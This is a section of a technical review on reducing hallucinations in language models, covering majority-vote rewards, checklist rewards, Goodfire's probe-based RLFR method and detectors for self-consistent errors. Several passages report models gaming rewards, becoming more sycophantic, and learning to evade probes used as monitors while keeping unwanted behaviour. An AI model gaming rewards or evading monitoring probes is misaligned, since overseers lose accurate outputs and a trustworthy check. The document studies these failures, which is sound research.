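When training rewards agreement across samples, an error the samples share can take over completely. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on majority-vote rewards until it answered almost every math question with "1". Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer is 1.

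*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop behind such collapses. A wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more likely, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper also found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case of the same pattern, in which agreement rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with true labels, but accuracy did not improve to match.

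FactTune-MC avoids the loop because it computes its scores only once, before training. Training can still strengthen an existing error, but the error's score doesn't rise as it becomes more frequent. Repeating the procedure with fresh samples from the trained model would remove this protection.

More samples don't help when a model favors the wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority of five samples is wrong about 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong about 85% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two-answer questions, extra samples quickly remove errors due to chance but make a wrong majority more certain. In general, no one can identify a wrong majority without outside information.

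Their own method therefore deals only with chance. It trains more cautiously on questions where the vote is close, and matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards an answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. Both are sensible ways to avoid learning from weak majorities, but neither can catch an error that every sample repeats, because that error has the largest possible share and lead. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

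#### Stable faults beyond factual errors

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied a broader version of the problem. They trained models to have particular faults, then applied seven methods that reward various kinds of consistency, in 602 runs. One fault was gaming a task's scoring, which the models did in many ways. Across all the methods, consistency training reduced it in 63% of runs. Another fault was sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, which the models did in much the same way each time. Training reduced it in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse.

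This fits the objection well, since the fault that varied across samples shrank and the stable one grew. But the comparison with FactTune is only approximate, because none of the seven methods scores separate factual claims by agreement, and much of the improvement came simply from training on the model's own output. The selection step does seem to have increased sycophancy. Training on one unselected answer per prompt left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while training on the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2 points. The average increase was 19.8 points on base Llama models and close to zero on instruction-tuned ones, so earlier training on human preferences may protect against this increase.

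#### Using a different model as the judge

Another model can supply some of the missing outside information. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward an answer when a model from a different family assigns its words high probability. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way, and LLM judges preferred its answers to those it gave before this training in 71% of comparisons. Training with a reward based on the model's own confidence achieved 58%.

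A second model helps only with errors that it doesn't share. Popular misconceptions appear in the training text of every model family, so they are the errors a second model is most likely to miss. The comparisons also measured the general quality of answers rather than their truth, and even a judge with random weights scored 56%.

### Rewards tied to what the model knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from a team at Baidu, presents a method meant to keep the correct facts that FactTune-MC tends to lose. The goal is for a model's answers to include as much as possible of what it can reliably get right, and little else.

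The team first samples eight answers per question from the base model and extracts their claims. A checker then compares every claim with a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, after removal of duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small model that estimates whether a new claim is true. During reinforcement learning, three scores make up most of the reward:

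$$R = \tfrac14\,R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac14\,R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac12\,R_{\text{truth}}.$$

Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Precision is the number of items stated correctly divided by the number stated correctly or contradicted. The last score is the small model's average truth estimate over all the answer's claims. If an answer gets six of ten items right, contradicts two and omits two, its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.75. With an average truth estimate of 0.80, the reward is 0.74. Smaller terms in the reward cover format, length and general quality.

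The table shows the effect of each part on Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions that need long answers, and all figures are percentages.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 |
| All three scores | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 |
| Truth estimate only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 |

Using the truth estimate alone as the reward gives the highest precision, but recall falls by almost half. An LLM judge preferred these answers to the base model's on only 37% of LongFact questions, compared with 95% for the combined reward. Averaging causes this problem again, and the checklist largely fixes it.

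Only the reinforcement learning stage is free of external retrieval, although the paper describes the training as retrieval-free. The checklist items and the labels for false claims come from Wikipedia. The method can therefore resist repeated errors. If all eight samples contain the same mistake and Wikipedia contradicts it, the claim becomes an example of a falsehood. The paper acknowledges that relying on the base model's knowledge could otherwise reinforce its mistakes.

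One of the paper's baselines, Intuitor, uses only an internal signal, the model's confidence in its own tokens. It raised a fine-tuned 14B model's FActScore from 48.7% to 52.7%, compared with 55.7% for the full method. On LongFact, it left recall at about 40%, while the full method reached 67%. So an internal reward improves accuracy on average, but here it did little to make answers more complete.

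### Paying for coverage as well as caution

Models commonly drift toward saying less when training rewards accuracy, whatever the source of the signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer full marks only if a judge found every claim supported, so each extra claim risked lowering the score.

With one version of this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy per claim on FActScore rose from 29% to 76%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The trained models also refused about 30% of the biographies. The shorter answers were still an improvement here, since these figures imply that true claims per answer rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 and false ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. A version that ignored the model's reasoning left only about 2.7 true claims per answer.

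Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a direct remedy. For each question, two models draft a list of the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merges the lists. Write $G = 1$ if an answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, $C$ for its coverage of the list, and $V = 1$ if a judge prefers it to an answer from the untrained model. The reward that worked best overall was

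$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,V.$$

Required points make up 80% of the coverage score, and optional points count only after the answer has covered all the required ones. Because the terms are added rather than multiplied, a thorough answer with one unsupported sentence still gets a score above zero.

The table gives averages over four tests for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
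|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only ($G$) | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only ($C$) | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made answers less detailed. In early runs with a DeepSeek model, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding coverage alone produced long answers with many unsupported claims. The combined reward improved both support and coverage over the untrained model, but it lost most of the gain in support that came from rewarding support alone.

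The averages make rewarding support alone look more harmful than it is, at least for the kind of hallucination this report covers, because two of the four tests supply a document to answer from. On LongFact, which is closer to a test of knowledge, the support-only reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 17% to 33% and left coverage about the same.

About 70% of the drop in average coverage comes from biographies written from memory. Coverage there fell from about 39% to less than 5% under all five rewards, including the one based only on coverage. The share of fully supported biographies also fell, from 10% to under 1%. The researchers attribute the low scores to gaps in the model's knowledge, but that doesn't explain why the scores fell. Either the training damaged the model's recall or the untrained model was tested under different conditions. Until someone finds out which,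 the study is good evidence about the balance between support and coverage, but not about biographies.

### Consistency across different questions

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in a much wider sense than agreement among repeated samples. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They propose scoring groups of answers to related questions. In the simplest version, the score is

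$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big] - 1,$$

where $R$ is a relation between two prompts and $S$ is the relation that should then hold between the answers. The score is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. For example, $R$ could be that two statements contradict each other, and $S$ that the model does not accept both. If it accepts that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in the country's feudal period.

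This could expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a model always says a politician was born in York when asked for her birthplace, but includes her when asked to list politicians born in Leeds. Twenty answers to the first question would all agree, but comparing answers to the two questions would reveal the conflict. But the score doesn't determine which answer to change. It is 0 whether the model changes its answers to agree on York or on Leeds.

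Pres and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's results on sycophancy among the risks, and they warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to say much. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. Either would help prevent empty answers but would not correct false beliefs that are consistent with each other. One of their examples, training a model to state how likely it is to be right, needs correct answers from outside the model.

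## Training with rewards read from hidden states: RLFR

The Baidu team estimated truth using a small separate model trained on claims checked against Wikipedia. A probe on a model's own hidden states can supply a similar estimate. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used such probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned open model from Google. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. They call the method RLFR, for "reinforcement learning from feature rewards", where a feature is a property that a probe can read from hidden states.

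The finished system hallucinates 58% less than the original model. Most of that reduction depends on probes that keep running while the model answers. The trained model alone accounts for only 10 of the 58 percentage points.

### Detecting invented names and dates during writing

RLFR builds on a detector from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The detector is a probe that estimates, as a model writes, the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated entity, such as an invented name, date or citation. The researchers chose entities because they have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

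The simplest version is a linear probe near the end of the network. The labels cover whole entities, which complicates the training. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token is wrong, but every token carries the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i}\ell(y_i,p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, $p_i$ is the probe's output for token $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The left-hand sum runs over tokens and the other over entities, where only the highest-scoring token counts. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe gradually learns to concentrate on the token that gives the error away. (The full version also gives tokens inside entities extra weight.)

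To collect examples, the researchers expanded LongFact's 2,280 prompts, which often drew vague answers, into a set about ten times as large called LongFact++. A language model proposed 1,000 narrow topics and wrote 20 questions on each. The researchers added 500 biography prompts from the FActScore work, about 1,000 requests for answers with references, and 500 questions on landmark American court cases. Each prompt ends by asking for as many specific details as possible, so the answers contain many checkable facts, and probably more false ones than answers to ordinary questions. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the entities using web search.

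On LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled continuations at each entity, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct entities, the probe with the 0.90 AUROC caught 72% of the hallucinated ones.

Probes trained only on trivia answers did worse on long texts, by about 0.10 in AUROC, so the expensive labels on long answers seem necessary. Probes transferred better between models. When one model's probe read text written by another model, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. RLFR relies on similar transfer, since one copy of Gemma reads what another has written.

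Obeso and colleagues also tried using the detector to make a model abstain. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. They stopped the answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. RLFR is meant to repair a suspect claim instead of dropping the answer.

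### How RLFR repairs claims and rewards the repairs

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a LongFact++ prompt.
2. A localization probe reads the hidden states at layer 20 and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
3. A classification probe reads layers 20 and 30 across the claim and estimates the probability that it is a hallucination. The program flags the claim if the estimate is at least 0.7.
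4. In a separate prompt, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct the flagged claim and writes a short passage that does so.
5. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the passage. One probe on its hidden states scores corrections, and another scores retractions.
6. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

Training rewards only the repairs, so any improvement in Gemma's ordinary answers is a side effect. All four probes are small attention networks rather than single weighted sums, so they can take the surrounding words into account.

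The external knowledge comes in before the reinforcement learning, through the labels for the probes. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about 5 million claims from them and checked each claim twice with web search. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported. The rest were uncertain, including those on which the two checks disagreed.

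Gemma then tried to repair the 1.1 million unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts at correction and retraction. Gemma initially kept 39% of the false claims, tried to correct 48%, and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the graded corrections succeeded, and most failed to address the actual error. Of the retractions, 69% withdrew the right thing.

The probes learned from these labels which patterns in Gemma's hidden states accompany false claims and successful repairs, not the facts themselves. New claims are not looked up during reinforcement learning, so if Gemma's hidden states contain no sign that a repair is wrong, the reward cannot reflect the error, even if a web search would have found it.

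#### The reward formula

The frozen Gemma also judges whether each repair is readable and specific. Repairs that fail get a reward of 0 or −0.2. For the others, write $p$ for the probe's estimate that the repair succeeded. The reward is

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\text{clip}(p-\lambda),$$

where clip keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95. Corrections that lack enough detail can earn at most 0.65. The term $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises or falls during training to hold retractions at about 40% of repairs.

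Suppose $\lambda$ is 0 and Gemma could write a retraction with a $p$ of 0.8. The reward for that retraction would be 0.52, so a correction would get a higher reward only if its own $p$ were above 0.52. The aim is for Gemma to correct a claim when it has the right information and retract it otherwise.

The limit on retractions matters because retractions are easier to learn than fixes. After 60 training steps, Gemma properly retracted about half of the hallucinations the monitor caught but fixed fewer than 3%. When training ended after 360 steps, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

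### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 LongFact++ prompts held out from training. The full system inserts each repair right after the flagged claim, and Gemma continues writing from there. The table shows the average number of hallucinations per answer.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
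| Trained Gemma, repairs inserted in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting repaired claims as resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last step is a net figure. The repairs resolved 3.1 false claims per answer, but they also withdrew or changed about 0.9 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake, and each of those counts as a new error in the scoring. Resolved claims also stay in the answer, so the reader sees the false statement first, then "actually, let me check that" and the repair.

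The largest contribution, 35 points, comes from what Gemma writes after a repair. Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Features as Rewards*, offers two explanations. An early correction stops the model from building further claims on the error, and it may also make the model more careful in general. Answers with repairs contained fewer claims, 59.1 compared with 63.6. This doesn't explain the drop in false claims, because the number of claims that Gemini did not mark as false rose from about 46 to about 50, although some of these may be in the repairs.

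Much of this effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. With the same monitor and inserted repairs, the original Gemma produced 31% fewer hallucinations. About 25 points of that reduction came from the effect on later text, even though Gemma resolved only about a fifth of the false claims the monitor caught. So even poor repairs seem to reduce later hallucinations. Inserting similar phrases at random places would show how much this effect depends on the probes finding false claims.

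The original Gemma wrote one repair for each flagged claim, while the trained model reached 58% by writing 32 and using the probes to choose among them. With a single repair per claim, the trained model reached about 57%. Reinforcement learning therefore added roughly 25 points to what monitoring achieved, and choosing among 32 repairs added only one or two.

Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the repairs they had used to train the reward probes. This did considerably worse than reinforcement learning. In a single run with the same monitor, it gave a 39% reduction, and the fine-tuned model's own answers contained as many hallucinations as before.

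### Missed claims and doubtful repairs

About 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false (its precision), and it caught 56% of all hallucinations (its recall). Of those it caught, the trained model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. So of the 9.6 hallucinations in an average answer, the monitor missed 4.2, and the model fixed 1.2, retracted 1.9 and mishandled 2.3. The monitor may be especially likely to miss errors that Gemma repeats in every sample, which are hard for probes to detect.

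A lower threshold would catch more false claims, but it would also flag more true ones, and the reader would lose nearly all of these because the trained model almost never keeps a flagged claim. The original Gemma kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, but after training that share was close to zero. This is probably because the published reward rules give no credit for keeping a claim.

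Some repairs that Gemini marked as successful are of limited use to a reader. Gemma had cited a study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)" on cancer metabolism. It then wrote that no specific study of this kind exists and that the link is generally understood from numerous studies. Gemini graded this as fixed, although the reader gets a vaguer statement and no source. Gemma also gave 2005 as the year the European Commission blocked a merger of the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom. The correct year is 2019. Gemma retracted the claim by writing that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005, and Gemini accepted this. A reader could easily conclude that the Commission never blocked the merger.

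In about 3% of answers, a bad repair disrupted the rest of the text. Asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma made a valid correction but then wrongly added that it had never heard of the case. After that, it repeatedly described the case and retracted the description. Prasad and colleagues expect that a stronger model, trained with repairs already in its text, would avoid this.

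### Effects on Gemma's ordinary answers

Without inserted repairs, the trained Gemma made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), whereas training for accuracy often leads a model to make fewer claims, as with FactTune-MC. Gemini compared the two models' answers to 999 prompts and chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other scores changed by a point or less. However, the original Gemma scored only 23% in these tests on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Google reports 84%. The test software probably marked many correct answers wrong, so these comparisons could miss some kinds of damage.

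### Probes, self-grading and a judge with web search

Grading repairs with Gemini and web search during training would have been very expensive. For the first 300 steps, Prasad and colleagues estimate

$$32{,}768 \times 300 \times \$0.035 = \$344{,}064,$$

from 32,768 repairs per step and a search fee of $35 per thousand requests. The probe rewards for the same steps took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics cards at $2.40 an hour each, or about $3,818. That makes the probes about 90 times cheaper. The estimate for Gemini leaves out everything except search fees, so the true gap could be larger. On the other hand, a more accurate reward might have needed fewer steps.

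The comparison also leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, twice each, or about a million searches, and graded roughly 660,000 repairs. At the same fee, this would cost about $58,000. For a single training run, the saving is then closer to sixfold than ninetyfold. Developers can reuse the probes, so the saving grows with each further run on the same model.

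A cheaper option is to ask Gemma to grade its own repairs. To compare this with the probes, Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 repairs for each flagged claim. Using the probes to choose among them fixed or properly retracted 34% of the caught hallucinations. Using Gemma's grades, on a scale from 1 to 10, fixed or properly retracted 22%, not much above the 17% from a single repair. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made it hallucinate more.

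So Gemma's hidden states contain information about a repair's quality that the model doesn't use when asked to grade the repair. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use such information. It may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts or fiction, earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the parts of the network that check facts may have too little influence on the output. The experiments don't distinguish between these conjectures.

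### One model as labeler and examiner

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for all four probes. It also found the hallucinations in the test answers and graded the repairs. If Gemini tends to reject true claims about obscure subjects, for example, the probes will learn to reject them too. Gemma will then learn to avoid or withdraw such claims, and Gemini will score this as an improvement.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are mostly consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand with independent web searches, but give no rate of agreement when describing these checks.

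Checks on Obeso and colleagues' labels, which came from Claude, give some idea of how noisy Gemini's labels might be. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude detected 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Gemini checked each claim twice, which should reduce random mistakes but not ones it makes every time.

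This problem could most easily affect the 10-point gain from the trained model alone, because that gain amounts to fewer than two claims per answer. A test with fixed answers, such as SimpleQA, would show whether the gain remains without Gemini as the grader.

### Whether a model can learn to satisfy the probe

Reinforcement learning changes a model in whatever way raises its reward, and a probe is an imperfect measure of truth. A model could therefore earn a high score without writing a factually correct repair. Its hidden states could change so that the probe's scores become inaccurate, or it could learn to use wordings that the probe scores too highly.

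In RLFR, the reward probes read hidden states from a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained cannot raise its score by changing its own hidden states. It could still raise its score with misleading wording. Checks that the text is readable and specific limit this, as does a penalty for moving far from a recent copy of the model.

The results suggest that these safeguards worked. During training, the share of caught hallucinations that a single repair resolved rose from 17% to 52%, according to Gemini's grades. If the model had only learned to exploit the probes, this share should not have risen so much. But the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, so the test would not reveal errors that Gemini and the probes share.

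The reward probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. When the probes chose the best of 32 repairs, the trained Gemma fixed about 23% of the caught hallucinations and retracted about a third, whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen one. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire conclude that changing the model's behavior was much easier than changing its representations, but they accept that longer training could alter this.

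Critics worry more broadly that training with probes could spoil their use as an independent check on a finished model. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an essay on the company's wider research program, argues that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. The essay grants that Goodfire's approach seems different from the usual case but leaves open whether the difference is enough to prevent this.

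*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether models trained against probes for harmful and dishonest answers learn to evade those probes. With fixed probes, the models quickly did so and kept the unwanted behavior. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, the models became less harmful and more honest, and a newly trained probe could still detect both properties. Honesty here meant not contradicting a stated belief under pressure, which is different from being factually right.

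The failure of fixed probes does not apply directly to RLFR. In that experiment, the probes read the model being trained, and the training signal passed through them into its hidden states. RLFR uses the probe's score only as a reward for text, and both the probe and the model it reads are fixed.

A smaller experiment, the Stanford course project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), used a probe's score as a reward to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with reinforcement learning. The probe distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by 12 points. Using it as the only reward lowered accuracy by 25 points, because the model learned stylistic habits that had merely accompanied correct answers. The probe was applied to hidden states from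 the model being trained rather than from a frozen copy, which may have made the probe easier to exploit.

Later work has borrowed the idea of RLFR without repeating the test on factual claims. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, subtracts a score for an unwanted trait from the reward. This reduced traits such as overconfidence that the researchers had deliberately trained into Llama-3.1-8B. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a score based on attention heads to reward a system that answers from retrieved documents. It keeps the scorer frozen so that the scoring stays the same throughout training.

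Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer, so a wrong solution could receive little reward even if its style raised the probe's score. A program can check arithmetic with almost no computation, but checking a claim about a merger or a court case requires a search. RLFR's additional checks cover only the form of a repair, so during training it relies entirely on the probes to judge truth.

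## Wrong answers repeated in every sample

FactTune-MC rewards agreement across samples, and RLFR bases its reward on probes of hidden states. Both depend on false claims differing measurably from true ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, agreement can't distinguish it from a consistent correct answer, and rewarding agreement can make the error more likely. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these self-consistent errors are and how well existing detectors find them.

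### Counting repeated errors

1. A model answers a question with greedy decoding.
2. An LLM judge compares the answer with the reference answer. Tan and colleagues keep the wrong answers and leave out refusals.
3. The model answers the same question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5.
4. A program checks whether the 16 answers all entail one another.
5. If they do, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent.

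An error counts as inconsistent if even one sample gives a different answer, so the inconsistent group includes errors the model makes 14 times out of 15 as well as pure guesses.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine instruction-tuned models, five from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science question set. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

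Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions, and a larger one makes 100 of each. The total halves, but the share of errors that sampling cannot reveal rises from 25% to 50%.

The models may get different questions wrong even though the count stays level. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's repeated errors but give the same wrong answer every time to questions where the smaller one guessed. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may be different for current ones.

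### How well detectors find them

For each model, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The sets had equal numbers of errors and matching numbers of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama3.1-8b on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
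| The model's own "True or False" judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy has to fail here, because it is 0, its lowest possible value, when all the samples agree. No correct answer can then look less suspect than the error. At best the two tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share $q$ of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0, then

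$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{q}{2},$$

which cannot exceed 0.5. With $q = 0.92$ it is 0.46.

The actual scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both question sets. Two of the eight were slightly above 0.5, probably because the entropy came from ten samples that may differ from the 15 used to define the error.

A probe can detect errors even when the answers don't vary. A model may give the same answer every time because it recalls a fact, or because it has learned little about the subject and one guess is much more probable than the others. Its hidden states can differ between these cases. The probe should fail mainly when an error comes from the same process as correct recall, as in the example of Obama and Chicago. This explanation fits Cheang and colleagues' results, but Tan and colleagues did not test it.

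The probe's 0.79 is also somewhat higher than a developer should expect, because Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, whereas a developer would normally train one on a mixture. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the signals available from a model's output into one strong detector and found that adding hidden states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. They tested all errors together, so hidden states may add more where the output signals are weak.

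#### Whether the result is circular

Testing a disagreement-based detector on errors chosen because the samples agree is partly circular. Darshan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three samples per question from each of four models and counted a wrong answer as repeated if at least two samples agreed on it. One model, LLaDA, answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the reference answer is football.

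They then kept the groups fixed and scored the errors in other ways. When they used word overlap between the full responses, the AUROC was 0.13 to 0.29 lower for repeated errors, and the gap appeared in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Signals from a single run of LLaDA still gave a gap of about 0.1. But when they used one set of LLaDA's samples to sort the errors and another to score them, the gap nearly disappeared on one of three question sets. Repeated errors seem harder to detect, but by less than the raw semantic entropy results suggest.

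### Reading a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have another model read the answer. The second model processes the question and the finished answer without writing anything, and a probe on its hidden states gives an error score $s_2$. The program combines this with the score $s_1$ from the original model's probe:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda\,s_2.$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, on validation data. For Llama3.1-8b on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all four models and both question sets, the average gain was about 0.06 on self-consistent errors and 0.03 on inconsistent ones.

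The remedy relies on different models repeating different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

That figure depends on a strict definition, which would exclude an error Llama made in 15 of 16 answers. It also depends on Llama being much the larger model, which may have answered many of the questions correctly. Overlap is far higher in studies of multiple-choice tests that count only the questions models get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A short list of options makes matches more likely, so the overlap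 on open questions is probably lower.

#### A different model or a better one

The second model could help because it is different or because it knows more. Tan and colleagues tried four models in that role on Qwen2.5-7b's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where Qwen2.5-7b's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Combined | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3b | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
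| Llama3.2-3b | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With Qwen2.5-72b, the best weight was 1, so the original model's probe contributed nothing. Most of the improvement with large models seems to come from having a more capable reader. The small Llama model is better evidence that using a different model helps, because its probe was worse than the original one and still added 2 points. The small Qwen model added only 1 point, but without error bars it is hard to say whether the two gains differ.

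Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also found that difference alone helps little. They had pairs of models judge the same ready-made claims. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

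In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These claims were not the models' own repeated errors, so the results don't contradict the 9.6% overlap, but they suggest choosing a second model mainly for its accuracy.

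#### Locating errors in another model's text

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested whether a smaller model could help locate the first token of each hallucination. Using SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) to read text by Mistral-7B gave a best precision–recall score of 0.242, compared with 0.221 when the detector used Mistral's own hidden states. Guessing would score 0.005.

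This check is useful because the smaller model is unlikely to contain more knowledge. But the test contained only 57 hallucinations, the researchers ran it once, and two of the five detector designs worked better on Mistral's own states. The text also came from a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, and Gupta and Buscaldi did not separate self-consistent errors from other errors. The study therefore offers only weak support for Tan and colleagues' explanation.

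#### What the remedy costs

A cross-model probe needs the weights of both models, labeled answers for training, and one pass of the second model over each answer. That pass is quick because the second model generates no text, but it can use a lot of memory. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, takes up more than the 8-billion-parameter model it checks. Gupta and Buscaldi's version, which reads several layers at every token, used so much memory that they could run it only after the text was finished.

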